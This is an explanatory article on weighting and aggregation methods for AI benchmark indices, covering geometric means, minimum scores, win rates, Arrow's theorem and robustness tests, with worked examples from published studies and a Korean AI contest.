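The ministry changes its criteria every round and calls this a "moving target". The biggest change in the second round, which made the Artificial Analysis index account for most of the 40 benchmark points, helped Motif. LG had the highest benchmark score in the first round, before Motif joined, with 33.6 points, but the lowest of the four in the second, with 20.6. Lee thinks changing the rules is defensible, but that explaining the changes afterwards can look like an abuse of discretion.

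The weights for the third round are already in dispute. Motif has said it won't take part, and staff at two of the three remaining teams told Seo (*과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, 2026) that the division of points could change. One of them wanted benchmarks to count for less. A participant quoted by Jang and colleagues warned that this would give more weight to the experts, whose marks were already the hardest to explain.

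The weighting could also change who wins. On the second-round scores, SK Telecom and Upstage would take the two final places at the current benchmark weight of 40%. If that weight fell below about 28% and the expert and user weights kept their ratio, LG would overtake Upstage and take the second place.

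## What a weight means when scores are not simply averaged

A weighted average lets a model make up for a poor safety score with extra points for coding, at a rate set by the weights. If coding has a weight of 0.5, and knowledge and safety 0.25 each, a model that scores 20 for safety instead of 48 needs only 14 extra points for coding to keep the same average. Giving safety more weight increases the number of extra points needed, but a model that scores high enough elsewhere can still make up the difference.

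Some index makers therefore combine scores in other ways, which changes what a weight means. The table applies four rules to four invented models, using the same weights as above. Each rule ranks a different model first.

| Model | Coding | Knowledge | Safety | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean | Average, with a minimum of 50 on each dimension | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
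| E | 96 | 92 | 20 | **76.0** | 64.2 | fails | 58% |
| F | 80 | 76 | 48 | 71.0 | **69.5** | fails | 42% |
| G | 68 | 66 | 70 | 68.0 | 68.0 | **68.0** | 33% |
| H | 98 | 30 | 50 | 69.0 | 61.6 | fails | **67%** |

### Weights as exponents

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and each weight becomes an exponent:

composite score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

For model F, this is 80^0.5 × 76^0.25 × 48^0.25 = 69.5. The weights now determine how percentage changes, rather than point changes, in different scores trade off against each other. Doubling a model's safety score multiplies its total by 2^0.25, or 1.19, whether safety rises from 20 to 40 or from 40 to 80.

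The rate in points therefore depends on the model's scores. One point of safety is worth

(weight of safety / safety score) / (weight of coding / coding score)

points of coding, which comes to 2.4 for E and about 0.5 for G. E falls from first place to third, and even perfect scores for coding and knowledge would only raise it to 66.9, still behind F.

The geometric mean also removes one of the hidden weights described earlier. Doubling every coding score raises all the totals by the same factor, so the order stays the same. But moving the zero point of a scale can change the order, which it can't do with an arithmetic mean. Subtracting 15 from every safety score, perhaps to correct for guessing, puts G ahead of F by 64.0 to 63.3. A score of zero on any dimension also makes the total zero, however small that dimension's weight.

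### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean in 2010. The new formula multiplies a country's scores for life expectancy, schooling and income, each raised to the power of 1/3. According to the UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, this addressed one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula, that a high score in one dimension could fully offset a low score in another. In the note's example, China scores 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for schooling and 0.584 for income, which gives an index of 0.663, compared with 0.673 under the arithmetic mean. The change lowered the index most for countries with uneven scores, but it had only a moderate effect on ranks.

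The three weights stayed equal, but the trade-offs changed a great deal. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its index.

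The formula explains these figures. Compared with an average on the same scales, the geometric mean multiplies the value of a year of life by

income score / life expectancy score

For China, that lowers the value from about $750 to about $515. Zimbabwe's income was close to $163, the bottom of the income scale, so its income score was nearly zero and a few extra cents of income raised that score by a large percentage. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

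In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (NYU Development Research Institute, 2010), Francisco Rodríguez defended the new formula by arguing that the index measures people's capabilities and isn't a utility function, so its rates of substitution don't put a value on a life. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that anyone who objects to perfect substitution is already objecting to a trade-off. This seems right, because a composite score that can rise when lives get shorter puts a value on a year of life, even if its makers don't describe it that way. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was flawed, but preferred to replace it with the Chakravarty index, which generalises the old index. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, also found Ravallion's criticism compelling.

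An AI index that used a geometric mean could have the same problem. With the weights in the table, a small model that scores 5 for coding and 80 for safety could gain one point in coding, fall to about 56 in safety, and keep the same overall score. A geometric mean mainly protects the lowest score, so it does little to protect safety in a model that is safe but weak at coding.

### A score for general intelligence

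A similar dispute concerns how to score general intelligence in AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper divides those abilities into ten, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and weights each at 10% to favour breadth. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, against 27% for GPT-4.

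Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that no amount of mathematics should make up for having no long-term memory. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

[(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati's measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

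| Model | Average, Hendrycks and colleagues | Average, Fourati | Geometric mean, Fourati | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should strictly be zero because its memory score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth, but the result depends heavily on the floor chosen. Recalculating from Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores gives 15 with a floor of a millionth of full marks, 10 with a millionth of a percentage point, and 39 with one percentage point. Nobody can measure memory accurately enough to choose between these floors. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30, its ordinary average would go from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean, using the first floor, would go from 15 to 54.

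Weights in a geometric mean are exponents, so the weight on a zero also matters a great deal within a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 70% for reasoning, a weighted average of five skills. GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, adapting to feedback, which had a weight of 10%. Fourati's weighted geometric mean for reasoning is 19%. Equal weights double the weight of the zero to 20%, and the geometric mean falls to 5%.

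Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% on the new measure is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles' makers could have produced almost any percentage by making the puzzles easier or harder.

The rule for combining scores can also change the order of models. Fourati lists scores on 17 benchmarks for four models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the unweighted average, but trails by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. Most of the reversal comes from a test of understanding computer screens, on which Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 only 3.5. That is a real weakness that an adopter might well want to know about. But the geometric mean also magnifies luck on tests that models can barely do.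 Claude's lead of 1.6 to 1.0 on a set of mathematics contest problems counts for more than GPT-5.1's lead of 61.6 to 47.1 on long texts.

The two sides' numbers differ more than their views do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

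### Minimum scores

A simpler way to limit compensation is to disqualify any model that falls below a minimum, as Ahuja does for bankers' documents. With a minimum of 50 on every dimension, only G qualifies, although it has the lowest weighted average of the four. The weights affect only the order of the models that pass.

Minimum scores are easy to explain and suit absolute requirements, but a model that falls just below the minimum fails outright. F fails because it scored 48 for safety. If the safety test has 100 questions, a model that answers half of such questions correctly in the long run would still score 48 or less about 38% of the time.

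Like a weight, the minimum reflects a priority. If the index maker lowers it to 45, F passes too and beats G by 71 to 68. If the minimum of 50 applies only to safety, H passes and beats G by 69 to 68.

### Win rates and Borda counts

To calculate a model's win rate, the index maker finds the share of other models that the model beats on each dimension, then takes the weighted average of those shares. The size of the gaps between models doesn't affect the result. H beats all three other models on coding, none on knowledge and two on safety, so its win rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.67.

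The Borda count, which Liu and colleagues used to turn people's rankings into weights, can also rank models. On each dimension, the four models get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. When there are no ties, a model's weighted points equal its win rate times the number of rivals, so ranking by points gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

A weight is now the number of votes a model gets for scoring higher in a category, however small the difference. Coding carries twice as many votes as knowledge or safety, so H's 2-point lead over E in coding counts twice as much as its 62-point deficit in knowledge. This makes normalisation unnecessary, because stretching a scale doesn't change which model scores higher. But a difference that may be pure luck can count as much as a huge one.

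As with the average places described earlier, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. Suppose we add a weak model that scores 60 for coding, 50 for knowledge and 10 for safety. E beats it on everything, but H loses to it on knowledge, so E draws level with H. Adding a second model with the same scores puts E ahead by 75% to 70%. E's developer could so take first place by entering two weaker models of its own.

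Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (*Vote'n'Rank*, 2022) tested several voting rules on the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language tests. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer affected the order. On GLUE, with 30 systems, this happened about 8 times on average with the Borda count and never with an ordinary or geometric mean. Counting only first places, as in many elections, reduced the number to about 5 but left many systems tied.

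All five voting rules ranked the same system first on GLUE as the average did, but three of them ranked a different one first on SuperGLUE. The human baseline on GLUE rose by as many as 13 places, depending on the rule. Rofin and colleagues also show how to stop a large group of similar tests from outvoting a small one. Each test in a group of three, for example, gets a third of a vote.

### Arrow's theorem

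No voting rule avoids every fault of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1950 for elections, and the proof carries over to models if each dimension supplies only a ranking. With at least three models and two dimensions, no rule for combining the rankings can do all of the following:

- give an overall ranking that doesn't contradict itself, whatever rankings the dimensions supply;
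- put one model above another whenever every dimension does;
- decide the order of two models only from how each dimension ranks those two;
- prevent any one dimension from always getting its way.

The win rate fails the third condition, as the two weak models showed.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a weighted average because an average uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. On a fixed scale, E's 76 and H's 69 stay the same when other models are added. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen thought that using such extra information could be justified, and even necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen was writing about a planner who judges which outcome is best for society. An index maker is in a similar position, since benchmarks have no preferences and the aim is to judge the models.

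But an average needs points that are comparable between dimensions, so someone has to justify the scales and how many points on one dimension should offset a point on another. Min-max scaling and z-scores also make a model's score depend on the other models again.

### Variety or stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how easily rankings change in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. For each benchmark, they calculated diversity, meaning how much its tests disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity to changes they considered irrelevant.

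For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. The models keep their expected order on that test, but the gaps between them shrink, which has the same effect on the ranking as giving the test a lower weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of correct and random answers that changed the ranking most, so their sensitivity measure shows how much a ranking can depend on its weights.

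Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed places. SuperGLUE, whose tests mostly agreed, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most about 12% of its pairs changed places. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs changed places. Even when no test could lose more than half its weight, 13% of the leaderboard's pairs changed places and one model moved about 45 places out of 100. These 100 models were the top of several thousand, so many of their scores were probably close.

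For the win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that would most change the order of that top fifth when added. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one top model by at least half the length of the list. These are worst cases, so ordinary additions should change the order less.

The trade-off doesn't mean that a stable ranking is better. The most stable benchmark Zhang and Hardt tried was a single test copied 100 times, and an adopter can't learn anything from it about a model's other abilities.

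### When a majority gives a consistent order

Another voting rule compares two models at a time and prefers the one that wins on dimensions with more total weight. Other models can't affect that comparison, but a dimension's influence may not match its weight. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two dimensions together outweigh the third, so all three have equal influence. If one dimension has a weight of 0.51, the model that wins on it wins the comparison, whatever the other scores are.

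Comparing models in pairs by a majority of measures can also produce a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on MMLU's formal logic questions by accuracy, response time and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking agrees with all three results. By searching through combinations of models and measures, the researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

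Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns that rule out cycles (the first two need an odd number of measures):

- The models fit on a line, and each measure has one favourite point on it, with models ranking lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- Any group of models splits into two parts, and every measure puts the same part entirely above or entirely below the other.
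- No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 did best on accuracy, GPT-3.5 did best on time, and a second version of GPT-4 did best on length. The three models could still be placed on a line with the second version of GPT-4 in the middle, and that version beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures, which gave 3,486 settings, on all 57 subjects. At least one pattern held on every subject in 46.5% of the settings. Across the 198,702 individual cases, each a single setting on a single subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65%, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

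That result is less reassuring than it looks, because four of the six measures are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer. With two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, majorities were consistent 99.94% of the time, mainly because the two accuracy measures nearly always outvoted the efficiency measure. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the figure fell to 80.84%. Adding near-copies of a measure makes the ranking more consistent by giving one priority most of the votes.

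On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, although 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues looked for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, which gave a shortlist in 18 cases. They suggest choosing from the shortlist based on the application's priorities, such as picking the most accurate model if accuracy matters most.

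## Reporting both versions and testing the ranking

An index maker who publishes a weighted average can add the unweighted one in a second column with almost no extra work. Readers can then see whether the top model differs between the two and which models gain from the chosen weights. But this compares only two sets of weights, and a ranking that is the same under both may still change under others.

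### Reading the two columns

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean language and literature score 30 argumentative essays. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and four older language models wrote six each. The scoring form has a maximum of 100 points, with 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Park and Han also recalculated the totals with equal weights for the three dimensions.

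| Essays by | 40/10/50 | Equal weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 75.9 | 81.9 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 79.6 | +5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 69.4 | 72.0 | +2.6 |
| Solar | 67.7 | 72.3 | +4.6 |
| School pupils | 53.4 | 53.5 | +0.1 |

Qwen2 comes first and the pupils last in both columns. This agreement means more if the two sets of weights are very different. A simple way to measure the difference is to add up all the increases, which gives the share of the weight that moves between criteria. Here organisation goes from 10% to 33%, so 23% of the weight moves, which is enough for a fair test. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%. Switching to equal weights moves only 2.4% of the total, so the two versions could hardly differ.

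Llama 3.1 and Solar swap places, but their totals are close in both columns. Most readers should treat such a pair as tied. An adopter who cares about organisation has a reason to prefer Solar, which scored 8.7 out of 10 on that criterion, against 8.1 for Llama.

A change of leader is more serious, because the winner then depends on the weights. This happened on one task in Ahuja's test of bankers' documents. The index maker should name both leaders in the headline and explain the weights. Stating the size of the lead in each column also helps, because a model that leads narrowly in one column and trails badly in the other is a risky choice for anyone unsure of their priorities.

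A ranking can depend on the choice of weights even when the weighted and unweighted averages agree. In South Korea's contest, both averages put the four teams in the same order, yet a larger weight on the Artificial Analysis index would have saved Motif.

### What the OECD handbook recommends

The OECD handbook treats the weights as one of several uncertain choices. It advises index makers to test the other choices too: which dimensions to include, how to fill in missing data, how to normalise the scores and how to combine them. The best way is to vary all of these choices, including the weights, in a computer simulation, recompute the ranking each time, and report the range of ranks each country, or here each model, can take.

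The handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results vary across all the runs, from sensitivity analysis in its narrower sense, which works out how much of that variation comes from each choice. If most of the variation comes from normalisation, for example, a long argument about weights is a waste of time. One of the handbook's summary measures is the average shift in rank, the average number of places that the items move from the original ranking.

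It also recommends going back to the separate scores to see what drives the total. AI benchmarks rarely do all of this, but several recent ones do parts of it.

### Rival sets of weights

The easiest test is to recompute the ranking with a few other sets of weights. The gap between two models is a weighted sum of their score differences, so it changes linearly as one set of weights is blended into another. If a model leads another under every set tested, it therefore also leads under every blend of those sets, but the test doesn't settle the order for any other weights. This makes the choice of sets more important than the number, since a few extreme sets can cover a much wider range of weights than a dozen close to the published one.

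In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four inexpensive models on ten psychology experiments, which the models had to complete in a web browser as human volunteers do. The score gives a weight of 0.15 to completing the experiment, 0.35 to accuracy, and 0.50 to "signatures", patterns that people reliably show in each experiment, such as taking more risks when the possible reward is larger. The researchers also tried weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and signatures alone.

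The first two alternatives lie at equal distances on either side of the published weights, so the published totals are almost exactly halfway between theirs. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scores 58.6 on the published weights and 56.8 and 60.5 on the other two. Using signatures alone is a much tougher test. Even so, the four sets together enclose only about 2% of the triangle of possible weights. (Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score, which bends the straight lines slightly.)

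The four models ranked in the same order under all four sets when the researchers averaged over every session. The researchers also averaged over only the "measurable" sessions, in which a model produced enough data to test at least half of the signatures by weight.

| | All sessions | Measurable sessions | Number measurable, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
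| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

When only measurable sessions are counted, Qwen3 moves from third to second if signatures get all the weight. But leaving out the other sessions had already moved it from last to third with the weights unchanged. Qwen3 often gave up early, and excluding those sessions hides its main weakness. An index maker who tested only the weights would have missed the effect of the choice of sessions, which mattered most.

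None of the four sets gives completion a weight above 0.20. With enough weight on completion, a program that presses random keys would rank first, because it finished every experiment and no model did. Even with the published weights, it scores 31.3, which is higher than Qwen3's score over all sessions. Fernandez and colleagues were right not to test weights that would put it first, since finishing an experiment by pressing random keys is no achievement. A test need not cover every weighting, but the index maker should say which ones it leaves out and why.

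### Leaving out one dimension

To find out whether a ranking depends on a single dimension, the index maker sets one dimension's weight to zero, scales up the others so that they sum to 1, and recomputes the ranking. The index maker repeats this for each dimension.

Zhu and colleagues did this for an index that ranks 158 benchmarks instead of models. Of its three components, discrimination measures how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, anti-saturation measures how much room for improvement it still leaves, and impact measures how many capable models report a score on it. Leaving out one component moved the benchmarks by an average of 11 to 16 places, and one benchmark moved 82 places. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first in the full index. Based on the published component scores, SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, would rank first without impact, and LiveCodeBench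 v6, another programming test, would rank first without anti-saturation.

*FinTrace*, which tests 13 models on long financial tasks, has a much more stable ranking. It averages nine measures equally, and the same three models stay at the top when any one measure is left out. This is partly because dropping one of nine equal measures redistributes only 11% of the weight, while dropping one of three redistributes about a third. The measures also overlap, since a model that plans its steps well tends to make good progress and give better answers too. The remaining eight measures therefore still contain most of the same information.

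Leaving out a dimension also tests only what happens when its weight is zero. In *FinTrace*, dropping one measure raises the weight of each remaining measure from 11.1% to 12.5%, so the test doesn't show how the ranking would change for an adopter who thinks a single measure should count for half the score.

### How many pairs changed places?

Index makers often summarise such tests with Kendall's rank correlation. It compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models:

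Kendall's correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Thirteen models make 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, the correlation is (77 − 1) / 78 = 0.974. This is the lowest value that *FinTrace* found when it dropped a measure, rebalanced the groups of measures or replaced the average with the median.

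The worst case was a single swap, which is a good result. Rebalancing the measures in *FinTrace* swapped the eighth and ninth models, which few buyers would care about. But the correlation would also be 0.974 if the first and second models had changed places. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the correlation alone, so the index maker needs to name the pairs that moved.

*FinTrace* compares its result with a conventional threshold of 0.8 for strong agreement. If the eighth of 13 models moved to first place, the correlation would still be 0.82. In longer rankings, a change of leader hardly affects the correlation. Zhu and colleagues mostly use Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on the square of the number of places each item moves. If the top two of their 158 benchmarks swapped places, the correlation would be 0.999997.

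The first few places therefore need a separate check, however high the rank correlation is.

### Tests that barely move the weights

A ranking can also pass a robustness test because the test is too easy. Zhu and colleagues calculate anti-saturation by giving a weight of 0.8 to a benchmark's current room for improvement and 0.2 to the room forecast to remain in 30 days. They varied the first weight between 0.6 and 0.9 and found rank correlations above 0.999. But the two parts are nearly equal for most benchmarks, such as 0.62 and 0.67 for Humanity's Last Exam, so changing their weights could hardly have affected the results.

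Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi (2025), in *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects*, compared equal and survey-based weights for an index from outside AI. The index estimates whether volunteers on 26 software projects feel safe to ask questions and admit mistakes. With equal weights, each proposed code change gets one point for each of nine signs that appears in its discussion, such as a comment from a reviewer. For the weighted version, the researchers surveyed 57 contributors and gave more weight to the signs associated with a stronger feeling of safety. The new weights changed the projects' scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, by an average of 0.08 and at most by 0.30.

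Those changes are small, but the survey had moved only about 9% of the weight. The researchers don't say how many projects changed places. The 26 scores run from 0.50 to 5.77, so neighbouring scores are about 0.21 apart on average, and a change of 0.30 could reorder some of the projects.

The table puts the tests on one scale, using the share of the weight that each one moves.

| Test | Weight moved | What changed |
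|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: 0.8 becomes 0.6 within anti-saturation | 7% | Average shift below one place, of 158 |
| Sesari and colleagues: survey-based weights | 9% | Scores changed by up to 0.30 |
| Fernandez and colleagues: nearby weights | 10% | No swaps |
| *FinTrace*: one measure dropped | 11% | At most one swap |
| Park and Han: all 16 criteria equal | 15% | No swaps |
| *FinTrace*: automatic measures get half | 17% | One swap |
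| Park and Han: three dimensions equal | 23% | One swap |
| Zhu and colleagues: one component dropped | 32–36% | Average shift of 11 to 16 places |
| Fernandez and colleagues: signatures only | 50% | No swaps over all sessions, one over measurable sessions |

Most of these tests move less than a quarter of the weight. Real priorities differ by more than that. Two of the developers behind the Dependency Confidence Index differed by 39 percentage points on the weight of security alone. Before calling a ranking stable, an index maker should test it with weights that differ about as much as readers' priorities do.

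Sesari and colleagues also checked whether their index measures what it is meant to. Across the 14 projects with survey answers, the correlation between the index and how safe contributors said they felt was −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Some projects had only one respondent, so this result doesn't prove that the index fails, but it doesn't support the index either. Changing the weights slightly could not have revealed this problem.

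### Critical weights for the top places

A critical weight is the weight at which two models tie. It shows how far a weight can move before their order changes, which testing only nearby weights may not reveal. *FinTrace* doesn't report critical weights, but readers can calculate them from its published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.737.

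Opus dominates Sonnet because the two tie on pass rate, which measures whether the final answer is factually correct, and Opus scores higher on the other eight measures.

GPT-5.4 has the highest pass rate of the 13 models, at 0.600, compared with 0.530 for both Claude models. If the other eight measures share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.4 overtakes Sonnet when pass rate has about 25% of the weight and Opus when pass rate has about 48%. In *FinTrace*'s own tests, no measure had more than 17% of the weight, but an adopter might well give half of it to whether the answer is correct.

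One of those tests gave the three automatic measures half the weight, which left Sonnet just ahead of GPT-5.4, by 0.786 to 0.783. Raising that weight to about 54% would have put GPT-5.4 second. The top three were the same in every test, but their order was less secure than that suggests.

Critical weights depend on how finely the index maker divides the dimensions. In the essay study, the pupils scored lowest on content, organisation and expression, so no weighting of those three could move them out of last place. But the form has 16 criteria, and the pupils had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied for the highest for creative wording. These three criteria make up 25% of the total. If the other criteria keep their relative weights, the pupils pass Solar when the three have about 51% of the weight, and take first place at about 74%.

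That makes the pupils' last place fairly secure, though not certain, as the three dimension scores implied. The readers also disagreed considerably about these criteria. One gave all four models higher marks than the pupils for natural phrasing, and another gave all four lower marks.

### Random weights

A critical weight usually follows one dimension at a time. To explore all the combinations, the index maker can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each model comes first:

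1. For each dimension, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln u.
2. Divide each result by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Calculate every model's weighted average and note which one comes first.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report each model's share of first places.

The logarithm makes every possible set of weights equally likely. If the index maker divided the raw random numbers by their sum, too many sets would have nearly equal weights.

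With three dimensions, the shares are areas of the triangle, so they can be calculated exactly. The table shows them for the Benchmark Health Index, based on the published component scores.

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 48% |
| SWE-Lancer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 28% |
| ZeroBench | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 15% |
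| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 4% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | under 1% |

Six of the 158 benchmarks can come first, depending on the weights. Humanity's Last Exam comes first under slightly less than half of all weightings, but that figure may make its lead look weaker than it is, because many of the weightings are extreme. Hardly anyone, for example, would judge a benchmark almost entirely by how many models report it.

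The index maker can instead limit the draw to a plausible range. If each component must have between 25% and 45% of the weight, the range has six corners, each with one component at 45%, one at 30% and one at 25%. Humanity's Last Exam comes first at all six, so it comes first everywhere between them, and no random draws are necessary. Its narrowest lead is 0.003, over SWE-Lancer. If the index maker widens the range to between 20% and 50%, SWE-Lancer comes first near one corner, where discrimination has 50% of the weight and impact has 20%.

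With many dimensions, drawing from all possible weights instead underrepresents adopters who care mainly about one measure. For *FinTrace*, Opus comes first in about 98.6% of draws and GPT-5.4 in about 1.4%. (GPT-5.4 ranks above Sonnet in about 22%.) But most of these draws spread the weight fairly widely. With nine measures, the chance that a particular one gets at least half the weight is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, compared with 25% when there are three. Banks that care mainly about correct answers are more common than that, so the 98.6% figure is little guide to which model would rank first for them.

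An index maker who reports shares of first places therefore needs to describe how the computer drew the weights.

### Luck in the scores

All of these tests treat the scores as exact, but real scores contain sampling error because they depend on which tasks a benchmark happens to include. Sampling error needs a separate test from uncertainty about the weights.

To measure sampling error, the index maker holds the weights fixed and resamples the results. A bootstrap draws a new sample from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. Fernandez and colleagues ran each experiment ten times per model and resampled those ten runs 2,000 times. Gemini 3 Flash came first every time, so lucky runs don't explain its lead, at least on these ten experiments. Individual results were much less reliable. On a gambling task, Kimi K2.5 averaged 63.2 with a standard deviation of 24.8,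 so a single run could have made it look excellent or poor.

Zhu and colleagues tested their index by adding random noise to the scores and by leaving out models at random. Noise with a standard deviation of five points out of 100 moved the benchmarks by an average of 9.4 places, while changing the weights within anti-saturation moved them by less than one. The index can therefore change far more because of errors in the data than because of that choice of weights. SWE-Lancer's position is especially uncertain because its near-perfect discrimination score comes from only three models. Its 28% share of first places could shrink or disappear once more models report results.

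Disagreement between judges is another source of error, unrelated to the weights. In the essay study, two readers gave Qwen2 the highest average total and the third gave GPT-4o the highest. Park and Han also repeated the comparison leaving out one pupil's essay and one model's essay, in every possible combination. The models stayed ahead in all 144 combinations, so no single essay explains the gap.

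*FinTrace* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, then repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Opus stayed first, but GPT-5.4 overtook Sonnet for second place. With DeepSeek's scores, the difference in correctness between GPT-5.4 and Opus is also larger, and the critical weight for pass rate falls from about 48% to about 28%. Critical weights are estimates too, so they should be reported with a range.

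After testing the effects of tasks and weights separately, the index maker can vary both together by resampling the tasks and drawing new weights in every run. If a model's rank varies mainly with the tasks, running more tests will help. If it varies mainly with the weights, more testing won't help, and adopters have to decide what they want.

### A short model report

All of this fits on one page. The example below uses *FinTrace*'s scores and a hypothetical investment firm whose analysts will rely on the model's answers.

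| Measure | Firm's weight | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer (pass rate) | 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.0625 | 0.668 | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| Right choice of tools | 0.0625 | 0.896 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| Relevance of each step | 0.0625 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.758 |
| Logical order of steps | 0.0625 | 0.902 | 0.808 | 0.742 |
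| Use of the information found | 0.0625 | 0.646 | 0.626 | 0.578 |
| Progress at each step | 0.0625 | 0.698 | 0.684 | 0.598 |
| Few unnecessary steps | 0.0625 | 0.926 | 0.879 | 0.966 |
| No repeated tool calls | 0.0625 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Unweighted average | | **0.788** | 0.750 | 0.737 |
| Firm's weighted average | | 0.675 | 0.654 | **0.677** |

The text under the table could read:

> Correctness has half the weight because a wrong figure could do us far more harm than a slow search. We have no strong view on the other eight measures, so they share the rest equally. Opus leads the unweighted average, and GPT-5.4 leads the weighted one. GPT-5.4 passes Opus when correctness has more than about 48% of the weight. It passes Sonnet at about 25%. Sonnet can't pass Opus under any weights. GPT-5.4's lead on our weights is only 0.002, and it would vanish if the judge had marked roughly 20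 of its 800 answers one point lower for correctness on a five-point scale. With a second judge, however, GPT-5.4 leads Opus by 0.641 to 0.600 on the same weights. We will try both models on our own questions, starting with GPT-5.4.
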